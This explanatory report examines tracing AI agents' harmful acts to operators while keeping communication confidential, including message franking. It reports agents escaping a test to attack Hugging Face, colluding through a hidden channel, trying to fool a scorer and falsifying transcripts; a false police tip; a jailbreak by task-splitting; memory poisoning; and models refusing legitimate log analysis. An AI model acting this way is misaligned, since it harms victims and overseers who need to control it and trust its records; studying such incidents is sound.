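# Attributing Harmful Actions to AI Agents While Keeping Communication Confidential

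## What does it mean to trace an act to an AI agent, and what should stay private?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and act through tools, messages or web requests with little supervision. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it. Most capable agents call a model hosted by another company, the model provider, which keeps an account for whoever pays for the calls. Attribution means linking an observed act to an agent, then to an account, then to a person or organisation.

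*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) presents agent attribution as a security problem that nobody had defined before. The target is the operator in the paper's formal definition, but only the account behind the model calls in its abstract. Much of the difficulty lies in linking that account to a person. The rest comes from the need to keep other people's communication confidential during the tracing.

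In a hypothetical case, Dana cancels her gym membership. Over the next week, an account called Member Care sends her forty messages on an encrypted messaging service, and the last few threaten to tell her employer about a debt she does not owe. The gym's manager says, and believes, that the gym sent nothing. But head office had hired a marketing firm to win back lapsed members, and the firm had deployed an AI agent instructed to reduce cancellations. Dana knows none of this and wants to know who is accountable.

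### From the act to a person

The first step is to establish which running agent sent the messages. Dana has the text, while the messaging service has only the sender's account and connection times. Neither can see what software sent the messages. Even the name of the model would not help much, because two instances of the same model can behave quite differently. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish an agent from an agent instance, which is one running copy with its own user, memory, tools and history. Ordinary internet traces do not identify instances reliably. An IP address, the number that marks a connection point on the internet, may change, and several users may share one. Login tokens are more reliable, but only inside the service that issued them. Chan and colleagues point out that a token cannot connect an agent's conduct on one site with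 its conduct on another, or a sub-agent with the agent that created it.

The evidence that ties a running agent to an account usually sits with the model provider. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider keeps a log, for a limited time, of each call's input, output, time, session and account. The provider cannot see what the agent then did with the output. In Dana's case, the threats are probably in the log among an enormous number of other sessions, but nobody at the provider knows about Dana. Chocron and colleagues call this problem the observability gap, because the victim's side sees the act while the provider sees the account, and neither can link the two alone. They cite the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which was attributed only after the victim's investigation and OpenAI's had connected.

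Operators who run a model on their own machines leave no such log because they have no provider, and Chocron and colleagues put them outside their scope. Other operators spread an agent's work across several providers. In February 2026 an agent published a personal attack on the programmer Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator later explained that they had switched between providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did.

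To link an account to a legal person, an investigator needs billing records or identity checks, which the model provider, the messaging service, a bank or an internet provider may hold. In *Untangling Attribution*, Clark and Landau (2011) compare an IP address to a street address, which identifies a location but not who lives there. An internet provider can supply a name only if it has kept a record matching IP addresses to the customers it bills. Other accounts can be traced only to a pseudonym. The operator in the Shambaugh case came forward without giving a name, and the AI Incident Database lists the deployer as unknown.

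Chan and colleagues call the missing step identity binding. Someone authenticates a legal identity and then links it to an agent or its actions, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver. They stress that the linked identity need not be public. An intermediary could hold it and release it only to authorised parties, or reveal only that the agent is linked to a real person.

### Why the traced person may not be to blame

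Clark and Landau describe attacks in which an intruder takes over computer B, uses it to break into C, and attacks D from there. An investigator who traces the attack back from D and stops at B has found another victim rather than the attacker. Agents allow a subtler version. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document retrieved in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session, with nothing looking odd at either time. If somebody planted such text where the marketing firm's agent would read it, the trail from Dana's phone would still end at the firm. Chu also notes that actions the operator authorised individually can cause harm in combination.

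There may also be no single operator to find. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts, who observed that a single workflow may combine a base model, a retrieval system, outside tools and downstream services, each managed by a different party. The logs needed to establish who controlled a decision may belong to yet another company.

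*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys how several disciplines use terms such as responsibility, liability and accountability. Someone can be causally responsible for a failure without being blameworthy. Liability depends on rules that carry sanctions. Accountability is a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct and another may question the explanation, judge it and demand a remedy. When a group acts, it can be impossible to tell whose contribution caused a failure, which the literature calls the problem of many hands. Once the act is attributed, Dana knows whom to question. The firm that set the objective and the gym that bought the campaign may then both have to account for their part.

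Tracing an act to the wrong party does its own damage. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), a guide for engineers who design internet standards, lists misattribution among the threats to privacy.

### What can stay private

Privacy in this setting covers what was said, who spoke to whom, and who someone is. Cooper and colleagues likewise treat the content of a communication, identities, and the fact that a communication took place as separate things an observer might want to know.

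The content of a message and the identity of the person behind it can be kept private separately. An encrypted messaging service cannot read its users' messages but typically knows which account wrote to which. Shambaugh's attacker published every word on an open blog while the operator's name stayed hidden. A proposal that protects confidentiality may therefore protect only one of the two.

Metadata is data about a message other than its content, such as who sent it to whom and when. It is harder to hide than content. Clark and Landau explain that every router that forwards a packet of data can see its source and destination addresses, unless people use special anonymity tools. An observer can also often tell a voice call from a video, even when both are encrypted. Cooper and colleagues use the term "traffic analysis" for such inferences from timing, size, direction and frequency.

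Suppose the law required every service to keep each message, each contact, and a verified name for each account. An official could resolve Dana's complaint in minutes by searching for the threatening sentence, finding the sender and looking up the name. The same official could also identify the sender of any other sentence. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) defines pervasive monitoring as widespread surveillance through the intrusive gathering of content or metadata, and this archive fits that definition. Jenkins and colleagues describe the problem as a paradox in the case of AI agents, because logs of user identifiers, interaction metadata and selected content support accountability but may themselves be surveillance. For example, a medical agent capable of a catastrophic error has to be auditable, but its audit trail may hold intimate details about patients.

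Clark and Landau opposed universal identification, arguing that it would not deter sophisticated attackers, who work through other people's machines, and would harm privacy and freedom of expression. The first argument is weaker in Dana's case, because the marketing firm never tried to hide and universal logging would catch it. The objection then has to rest on the harm to everyone else. Chan and colleagues mention risks to personal safety, whistleblowing and the expression of novel ideas, and add that attackers could break into a store of identities as they have broken into existing login systems.

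### The cryptography in plain words

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message. The service that carries it has no key. Knodel (2023), in *Definition of End-to-end Encryption*, a draft for an internet standards body, lists its features as confidentiality, integrity and authenticity, meaning that outsiders cannot read a message or alter it unnoticed, and each end can tell whom it is talking to. Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues point out in *Fast Message Franking* that a provider unable to read messages cannot verify complaints about them. A recipient can send the provider a screenshot, but anyone can fake a screenshot.

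Dana's own phone can verify that the messages came from Member Care, commonly with a *shared-key authentication code*. Both devices hold the same secret key *k*. The sender's device computes a short tag from the key and the message, *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), and sends it with the message. Dana's phone repeats the computation and compares the two tags. If they match, the message came from a device that holds *k*. Only two devices do, and Dana's did not send the message, so Member Care's did. This convinces Dana but nobody else, because her phone could have produced a valid tag for any message she invented.

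Only someone with the signer's secret private key can produce a valid *digital signature* on a message *m*, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A signature could therefore convince a court that a threat is authentic, but it could also convince a blackmailer that a confidential message is authentic, even years later. A signature also identifies a key rather than a person, so a thief who copies the private key can sign as its owner.

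*Deniability* means that a leaked transcript does not prove to outsiders who wrote it. Shared-key codes preserve deniability, while signatures on messages destroy it. Deniability protects both a journalist's source whose chats leak and Member Care. Much of the technical work on abuse reports therefore seeks evidence that convinces the moderator, meaning whoever receives and checks such reports, but is worthless to anyone else.

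One tool for that is the *commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. The sender's device picks a random value *r*, computes a short value *c* = Com(*m*, *r*) from the message *m* and *r*, and hands over *c*. A secure commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can learn *m* from *c* alone, and binding, meaning the sender cannot later find a different message that fits the same *c*. To open the commitment, somebody reveals *m* and *r*, and anyone can then recompute *c* and compare. A messaging service could handle a commitment for every message and learn no content until a recipient chose to open one.

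*Linkability* is the ability to tell that separate acts came from the same agent or person, even without a name. Cooper and colleagues define its opposite, unlinkability, as an observer's inability to tell whether two items are related. Say the agent has threatened three hundred other former gym members. A moderator who can link those messages can stop them all without learning who is behind them. But linking an ordinary person's harmless acts produces a profile, and a single slip, such as revealing a delivery address, then connects the whole profile to their name.

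### What agents change

Chocron and colleagues concede that agents are not inherently more anonymous than humans, that victims of human attackers have the same difficulty identifying who is responsible, and that investigators can already solve individual cases with platform records, financial trails and legal process. They worry about whether investigators can keep up with the number of cases, and cite the public catalogue of software flaws as a precedent. Submissions to the catalogue rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US standards agency NIST, which annotates the entries, processed a record of nearly 42,000 in 2025, but its backlog still grew. This is evidence about software flaws rather than harmful agents, and the worry carries over only if agents cause incidents faster than investigators can close them.

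The agent that attacked Shambaugh worked day and night for 59 hours and published its attack eight hours in, according to The Shamblog, which reconstructed the timeline from the agent's public activity. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent may act faster than any human supervisor could review. One operator can also run many agents at once. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent might split a harmful task among sub-agents, in which case each piece may look innocent.

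A human suspect also still exists a week later, but a running copy of an agent may have changed, or ended minutes after the act. Shambaugh called the agent "ephemeral, editable" and endlessly duplicable. The default version of the file that set its character included instructions to modify that file, so anyone who inspected it afterwards could not be sure it was the version the agent had used. Unless somebody made a record at the time, the stable things to look for are the account and the operator.

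Agents can also cause harm that no operator wanted. Chocron and colleagues imagine a customer-retention agent that discovers that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations and escalates to harassment, and a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overloads another company's servers. The people behind such agents are not hiding and might welcome being told about the problem. A label identifying the operator would be enough to reach them. A fraudster will remove the label, so tracing fraud requires a method that works even when someone is trying to defeat it. A proposal that works well in one of these cases can be nearly useless in the other.

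An AI agent's messages raise privacy concerns even though software has no private life. According to Cooper and colleagues, the privacy interest belongs to the person a program communicates for and to anyone else its messages describe. An agent that books medical appointments, for example, includes its user's diagnosis in its messages. Opening all agent traffic to inspection would therefore expose private information about the people the agents work for.

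### The families of proposals

Published proposals address different steps in tracing an act to a person. Message franking lets a recipient prove to a moderator what an encrypted message contained and who sent it. After a report, traceback reveals the chain of people who forwarded an encrypted message, while source tracking reveals only its first sender. Agent identifiers label an agent or one running copy of it. An issuer can attach credentials to these identifiers, which are signed statements about the agent or its operator that others can verify. Signed provenance is a set of digitally signed records of which agent did what, and on whose authority. Other researchers search the model provider's logs for something distinctive that the agent has read, which an investigator may have planted. Identity escrow hides an operator's identity from everyone except designated parties, who may reveal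 it under set conditions.

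## How were agents identified in the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into production systems at the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a set of test tasks called ExploitGym, and did not know that its agents had got out of the test and were attacking someone. Eleven days after the first recorded action of the attack, the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident.

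### What each company knew

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. The company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intruder, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. By then the company had a log of more than 17,000 actions. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was running from a swarm of short-lived computing environments and that the software looked like a tool for security research, but not whose system it was. It suspected either a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, both inside OpenAI and with safeguards reduced for the test.

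Some of the best evidence lay outside Hugging Face's systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents had worked from software that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered part of the agents' logs from that outside machine. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes the reconstruction. In its summary, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company says it matched those logs with its own platform records and recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. An investigator who only followed the connection back from Hugging Face would have arrived at Modal's customer, who was another victim, as in the relayed attacks that Clark and Landau describe.

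OpenAI had its agents' transcripts but had not linked them to any attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests inside the company's research systems. OpenAI says in its technical report of August 2026 that nothing at the time suggested a connection to Hugging Face. The activity that triggered the alert was not part of the events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. The agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the tool would not have raised this alert if they had stopped on 13 July.

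### How the two investigations met

The agents had been storing files in somebody's account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face access keys among those files. These are the tokens and passwords that software uses to log in to a service. The responders contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the keys, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the exchange from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised that the attack was its own.

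The matching keys alone were fairly weak evidence, because the agents had found many of them exposed on the public internet, where an unrelated intruder could have found them too. But Hugging Face also reported finding the storage account and the hostname of an internal OpenAI server during its investigation. Coincidence was very unlikely to explain all three. On 16 July, Hugging Face had said publicly that it did not know which model was behind the attack, but by 20 July at the latest, its evidence contained a name that led to OpenAI.

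On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI's own alert did flag the activity, but linking it to Hugging Face also required Hugging Face's records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened.

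Attribution came eleven days after the first recorded action, nine days after the first compromise of Hugging Face's production systems, and four days after the public disclosure. Four days is quick, but the conditions were unusually good. OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider, so nobody had to trace a customer account to a person. OpenAI and Hugging Face both had security teams, and OpenAI admitted responsibility within a day of finding the link.

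The admission did not settle who was liable. Schneier asks why the US authorities are not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from a lab. He also suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. The public could not rule out that a Chinese company's model was responsible during the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's announcement.

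### Seven hundred agents, one operator

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the agents' conduct. This report of 26 August, by two researchers at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one at the safety group Redwood Research, describes how agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to talk. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack.

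The agents had no messaging service, so they wrote to one another inside Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for its test agents. In May they left notes there as files, and in July they put messages in folder names. The recipients were other agents that mostly had the same goal, so they had no reason to report the messages to a moderator. Any method that depends on a recipient's report would therefore have been unusable.

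OpenAI writes in its report that communications between agents are "not inherently problematic, but have the potential to create risk". It trains its models to delegate work to sub-agents and exchange information through an official tool. In this case, agents with separate tasks, which were not supposed to know about each other, collaborated through a channel that nobody had provided. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but that the more serious kind, such as passing on data the other agent should not have had, had risen sharply. One reason to take the risk seriously is Wijk and colleagues' finding that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some ran experiments that endangered their own task to get information for the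 group.

Cooperation on this scale makes it hard to say which agent did what. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, started the main message board. A later agent with the same task took a similar name and became the chief organiser, sending roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed its assignments on, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was a name. Login records would not have helped much either, because many of OpenAI's agents shared the same access key to Artifactory until OpenAI withdrew it in early July.

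Cranefield and Oren's problem of many hands therefore appears among the agents in an extreme form. It matters less for identifying the operator, because all 700 agents were traced to OpenAI. That is enough for somebody seeking compensation or an explanation from the operator, but the transcripts proved hard to replace for finding out why the attack happened. Hugging Face had inferred from its own evidence that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

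The transcripts were not entirely reliable. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had at least once made it look as if it had run a different command, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, and that the agents made little effort to deceive human reviewers. The two accounts can both be true if the agents altered one record of their actions while OpenAI kept another. An investigator who had only the altered record would have nothing to compare it with. Hugging Face had its own platform records to compare with the agents' logs.

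### What OpenAI found when it looked back to May

In a later investigation, OpenAI found activity that began two months before the intrusion. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had it, and by the next day other agents were finding such notes and writing their own. On 13 May an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed access key to search for the same file. On 26 May agents found six more exposed keys, used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, and set up a small program there to relay web requests. OpenAI says that this activity happened in an unrelated research project and that it has no evidence of a connection with the July intrusion.

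The episode matters for attribution because the keys belonged to users, and in Hugging Face's records a request made with a user's key looks like a request by that user. Anyone who had noticed the strange repository in May and traced it to an account would have found a person whose only mistake was to let a key leak. In July the agents found 14 more such keys in a public dataset and shared them on the message board.

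People inside OpenAI saw parts of this as it happened. Around 26 May, an internal team observed the message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders correctly linked it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took Artifactory offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

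OpenAI had identified the agents, by test and by channel, two weeks before they entered Hugging Face's production systems. The failure was in how people used that information. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, about a known attack, and Wijk and colleagues did not set out to check it.

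### A false tip that nobody traced

Hugging Face knew that something was wrong, but the police in Philadelphia had much less evidence to work with. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website, and the tip ended up in spam. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a set of such cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers actions that Claude models took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that month in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

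The delay was far longer than in the Hugging Face case, although the act was far simpler. Nobody had reason to look for the author of a single message in a spam folder, so identifying the agent depended on Anthropic examining its own records. The harm was small, but a more plausible tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person, and two months is a long time in an investigation. However, people who send tips to the police often have good reason to stay anonymous, and requiring a verified identity for every tip would deter witnesses as well as agents.

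Anthropic had searched its records before, and on 30 July it disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 items from its cybersecurity work. While reviewing the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI likewise found that its models had used exposed keys to enter four accounts on four other services, as well as a few accounts in other tests. It promised to notify the services' owners. In these cases the model provider searched for victims, whereas Hugging Face already knew it was a victim and was trying to identify the attacker. A provider can find victims this way only if its own records show the acts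 and it decides to look.

### When the operator is malicious

OpenAI and Anthropic did not intend to attack anyone, and they disclosed the incidents once they knew about them. An espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025 better shows what happens when an operator hides. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a group that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. The agent did most of the work, and people stepped in at a few decisions. The operators told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own.

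Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The company says the disguise worked for a while because each request looked like routine security testing, but the sustained activity eventually exposed the accounts. It then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It closed accounts as it identified them, notified organisations that the group had attacked, and brought in the authorities. The ten days do not include the time the operators were active before detection.

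The investigation traced the acts to accounts, and the accounts to a group that Anthropic judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. It did not publicly name a person, and Anthropic published too little technical evidence for outsiders to check the judgement. After the accounts were closed, the people behind them could still try to open others, or move to an open-weight model on their own machines, where no provider would be watching. In the Hugging Face case, the last step of attribution, from an account to a legal person, took no effort because the operator was a well-known company using its own model. Investigators may never complete that step when the operator is a state's intelligence service.

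### Whose messages the investigators read

The two kinds of case also differ in whose privacy was at stake. Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and a copy of the message board. OpenAI could share these without compromising any customer's privacy because its own staff had set the tasks. It withheld information mostly to protect intellectual property, for example by limiting the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

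A customer's agent would leave a very different record. An investigator who opened the transcripts of the marketing firm's agent to find out who threatened Dana would also see the names, debts and replies of the other former gym members, along with whatever else the firm had let the agent read. The espionage case raised the same privacy problem from the start, because Anthropic could recognise the pattern only by examining what its customers were doing with the model. That kind of detection has to cover innocent customers too, since nobody knows beforehand which customers are guilty. It is a separate question whether a provider could answer a victim's request with a narrower search of its logs.

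Even Hugging Face's evidence was sensitive. Its attack log contained working access keys, and the intruder had read some records tied to customers' search queries. The company first tried to analyse the log with Anthropic's models, but Forlini reports that they refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model on its own machines, and it counts keeping the attacker data and access keys within its environment as a benefit.

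The transcripts were hard to analyze even with full access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free model access. The transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and a small fraction of the relevant communication was missing from their data. Dana, by contrast, has no security team and no server logs to compare with anyone's. Her evidence is forty messages on her phone, and she would first have to convince somebody that they are genuine.

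## How can a recipient prove what an encrypted message said?

Dana's phone can verify that the threats came from Member Care, but she can't use that check to convince anyone else. She could send the messaging service a copy of the messages. Mayer (2019) points out in *Content Moderation for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* that this is easy, because an app only needs a button for reporting a message. It is harder to give the service grounds to believe that this sender sent these words at this time.

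In 2016 Facebook introduced a method for this called message franking. It was part of Secret Conversations, an optional end-to-end encrypted mode of the Messenger app. Facebook compared this to putting a cryptographic stamp on a message without learning its contents.

### One message from start to finish

Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations* (2016) sets out the steps. Suppose Dana's service follows them, and Member Care sends her a message *m* at 21:14 on a Tuesday, "We will tell your employer about the debt."

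1. Member Care's app picks a random value *r* and computes the commitment *c* = Com(*m*, *r*). It encrypts *m* and *r* together for Dana's phone, then gives the service the encrypted package and *c*.
2. The service cannot open the package, but it knows which account is sending it and to whom. It computes a stamp, *s* = MAC(*K*, *c*, sender, recipient, time), using a secret key *K* that nobody else has. It passes the package, *c* and *s* on to Dana's phone.
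3. Dana's phone decrypts the package, recomputes Com(*m*, *r*) and compares the result with *c*. If the two differ, the phone discards the message without showing it. If they match, it displays the message and stores *m*, *r*, *c* and *s* with the names and the time.
4. If Dana reports the message, her phone sends the service *m*, *r*, *s*, the names and the time. The service recomputes *c* from *m* and *r*, then uses *K* to check that *s* is the right stamp for that *c*, that sender, that recipient and that time.

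Before the report, the service knows that Member Care's account sent Dana a message at 21:14. It also knows when her phone received and displayed the message, because Facebook did not end-to-end encrypt delivery and read receipts. It has seen *c*, which looks like random digits. After the report, it knows the sentence and that Member Care's account sent it. It learns nothing about the other thirty-nine messages unless Dana's report includes them. It also doesn't learn who runs the account or whether a person or an agent wrote the threat.

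The stamp has to cover the names as well as *c*. If the service stamped only *c*, someone could send an abusive message between two of their own accounts and then present the stamp as proof that Member Care sent it.

The service does not have to archive anyone's messages or commitments for this, because the evidence stays on the recipient's phone. If Dana deletes the chat, the evidence is lost. Secret Conversations let users set messages to disappear, and Facebook's app kept the text for a short time after it vanished from the screen so that the recipient could still report it. Facebook changes *K* periodically, so checking an old message also requires the old key.

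Secret Conversations was a separate mode that users had to choose. Facebook's parent company, Meta, began encrypting Messenger chats by default in December 2023. Meta's *Building end to end security for Messenger* (2023) names Secret Conversations and WhatsApp as the two systems the company built on. Its Messenger safety page, *Connect with confidence*, still offers the Secret Conversations document for download.

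### What franking has to guarantee

A recipient must not be able to frame a sender. In the notation above, nobody should be able to find a different message *m′* and a value *r′* such that Com(*m′*, *r′*) = *c*. Otherwise Dana could receive "Have a nice day" and falsely report that it was a threat. Cryptographers call this property receiver binding.

A sender must also not be able to send abuse that the recipient can read but not report. If Dana's phone displays *m*, a report of *m* must pass the service's check. The comparison in the third step provides this property, which is called sender binding. It matters for agents because an operator can write its own software instead of using the official app. Such software could send a *c* that does not match the message, but Dana's phone would then discard the message without displaying it.

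Unreported messages must stay confidential. Neither *c* nor *s* reveals anything about *m* to the service or an eavesdropper. Each message has its own *r*, so reporting one message does not open the others.

Facebook added a fourth goal, which it called third-party deniability. Only someone who holds *K* can check a stamp, so a leaked stamp proves nothing to a newspaper, a blackmailer or a court. Mayer notes that a reported message may become evidence in a criminal trial. With this design, the service would have to vouch for the message, and the court would have to trust the service, because whoever holds *K* can compute a valid stamp for a message that nobody sent.

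All of this assumes that one service handles the message and can see who sent it, so messages with hidden senders and messages that cross between services need other designs.

### Encryption that commits to one message

Facebook supported its design with informal arguments. Paul Grubbs, Jiahui Lu and Thomas Ristenpart gave the first formal treatment of message franking in 2017. They defined a new kind of encryption because the standard kind lacks a property that franking needs.

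Standard authenticated encryption prevents outsiders from reading messages between two honest people or altering them unnoticed, but it does not guarantee that an encrypted message has only one possible content. In the talk *Message Franking*, Grubbs explains that with the fast schemes in common use, the same ciphertext can decrypt to different messages under different keys. This is harmless between friends, who have no reason to prepare such a ciphertext. But in an abuse report, two people accuse each other, and either may have chosen the keys dishonestly.

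Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart called their solution compactly committing authenticated encryption. A short part of the ciphertext also serves as a commitment to the whole message, so neither the sender nor the recipient can later claim that the message said something else. "Compactly" means that this part stays short however long the message is, so the service can stamp a long video with as little work as a short greeting.

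They proved that Facebook's method for text messages meets the security goals. But it is slow because the sender's device has to process the whole message three times. They designed a version that needs two passes, while the fastest standard schemes need roughly one. The difference is unnoticeable for a sentence like Member Care's, but it adds up for pictures and videos. Facebook therefore encrypted attachments with AES-GCM, a fast and widely used standard scheme that does not commit to one content.

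### The invisible salamanders

Dodis and colleagues showed in 2018 that this shortcut broke sender binding. A malicious sender could send a picture that the recipient could see but not report. The researchers called these pictures invisible salamanders.

Facebook franked the message that delivered a picture, but that message contained only a key and a fingerprint of the encrypted file. The stamp therefore proved which encrypted file the sender had sent but not, as everyone had assumed, which picture it contained. With AES-GCM, the same file could decrypt to an abusive picture with one key and a harmless picture with another. When Facebook's software assembled a report, it treated the two pictures as copies of the same attachment and sent the moderators only the harmless one.

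The other guarantees apparently held. In particular, the flaw did not let a recipient frame an innocent sender, although the 2017 work had led people to expect this kind of failure from encryption that does not commit.

Dodis and colleagues told Facebook about the flaw before publishing it. Facebook changed its server software to remove duplicates more carefully and paid the researchers a bounty. They call the repair ad hoc, since the encryption still did not commit to one picture, and argue that a committing scheme would have prevented the problem. They also proved that no scheme built in the same computationally efficient way as AES-GCM can provably bind a sender to one message. They designed a committing scheme that needs only a single pass of a standard hash function, which made it the fastest committing scheme at the time.

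The 2017 proof was correct, but it covered only text messages, and the flaw was in the attachments and in the software that prepared reports. Outsiders could not inspect much of that software, so Dodis and colleagues needed Facebook's help to understand how their attack worked. Independent researchers can therefore check a published franking protocol fairly thoroughly and still miss a fault in how a company handles reports.

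### Is deniability worth keeping?

Without franking, Member Care could tell the moderator that Dana had invented the threats, and the moderator could not disprove this. Franking removes that defence for everyone, including people with a good reason to want it.

Kamara, Knodel and colleagues (2021) accept the loss in *Outside Looking In*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit that works on privacy and free expression. They reply that one of the two participants has chosen to disclose the message, that only the participants hold the decryption keys, and that franking gives nobody else a back door. They add that franking helps recipients, since someone who is sent illegal images can prove that they received them and were not the source.

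Kamara and colleagues report that WhatsApp and Signal do not use franking, and explain that deniability is considered important for privacy in the protocol both services use. But Facebook built Secret Conversations on the same protocol and added franking, so the protocol does not rule out franking.

The reply is convincing in Dana's case but weaker where people have reason to fear the moderator. A government that seizes a recipient's phone could order the service to check the stamps on it, and would then have the proof that deniability was supposed to prevent.

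*On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2021), a blog post by an applied cryptographer on nadim.computer, stresses that reporting is voluntary but that the app and the service automatically compute franking tags for every message. The post describes franking as traceability presented as abuse reporting. It argues that a government that already knew the words of a message could have the service confirm who sent it.

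That argument leaves out that the service also needs *r* to test a guess about *m*. The sender's app destroys its copy of *r* after sending, and the service handles *r* only in encrypted form, so *r* has to come from a recipient. The post allows for "minor changes" to the app, but giving the service *r* for every message would be a major one, because the service could then test guesses about anyone's messages. Facebook's published version of franking does not permit this, but users have to trust the company not to alter the app. Kamara and colleagues warn that newer variants of franking could break the guarantees of end-to-end encryption, and they ask companies to state exactly which properties their version has.

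### What people weigh up before they report

A report can expose much more than the offending sentence. When somebody reports an account on WhatsApp, the app forwards the last five messages of the conversation to moderators, and Messenger forwards the last thirty, according to *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I’ve Sent?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). If Dana had told Member Care that she was leaving the gym because of an illness, a moderator might read that too. In a group chat, the moderator might also read messages from people outside the dispute.

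Wang and colleagues interviewed 16 users of encrypted messaging services to find out how much this matters to them. They recruited participants through social media, university chat groups and privacy forums, and 11 of the 16 had reported a message before. The interviews lasted 68 minutes on average. Participants first arranged cards on a digital board to show which data they thought a report would give to whom. They then looked at invented conversations in which a user had revealed something personal and received abuse about it, and decided whether to report the abuse, to whom, and how much to include.

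Almost no participants worried about account and device data, mainly because they assumed the service already had it. One mentioned that device data could help moderators recognise a bot. Participants were far more concerned about showing moderators their own messages. One asked whether a report was "worth the sacrifice of revealing whatever I've sent", which gave the study its title.

Participants tended to report abuse that appeared in a group chat, where other people would see it, but not abuse in a direct message, which they could delete. This is discouraging for a case like Dana's, where every threat arrives in a direct message. Some participants saw no point in reporting an abuser who already had their home address, since the abuser would still know it after the account was closed.

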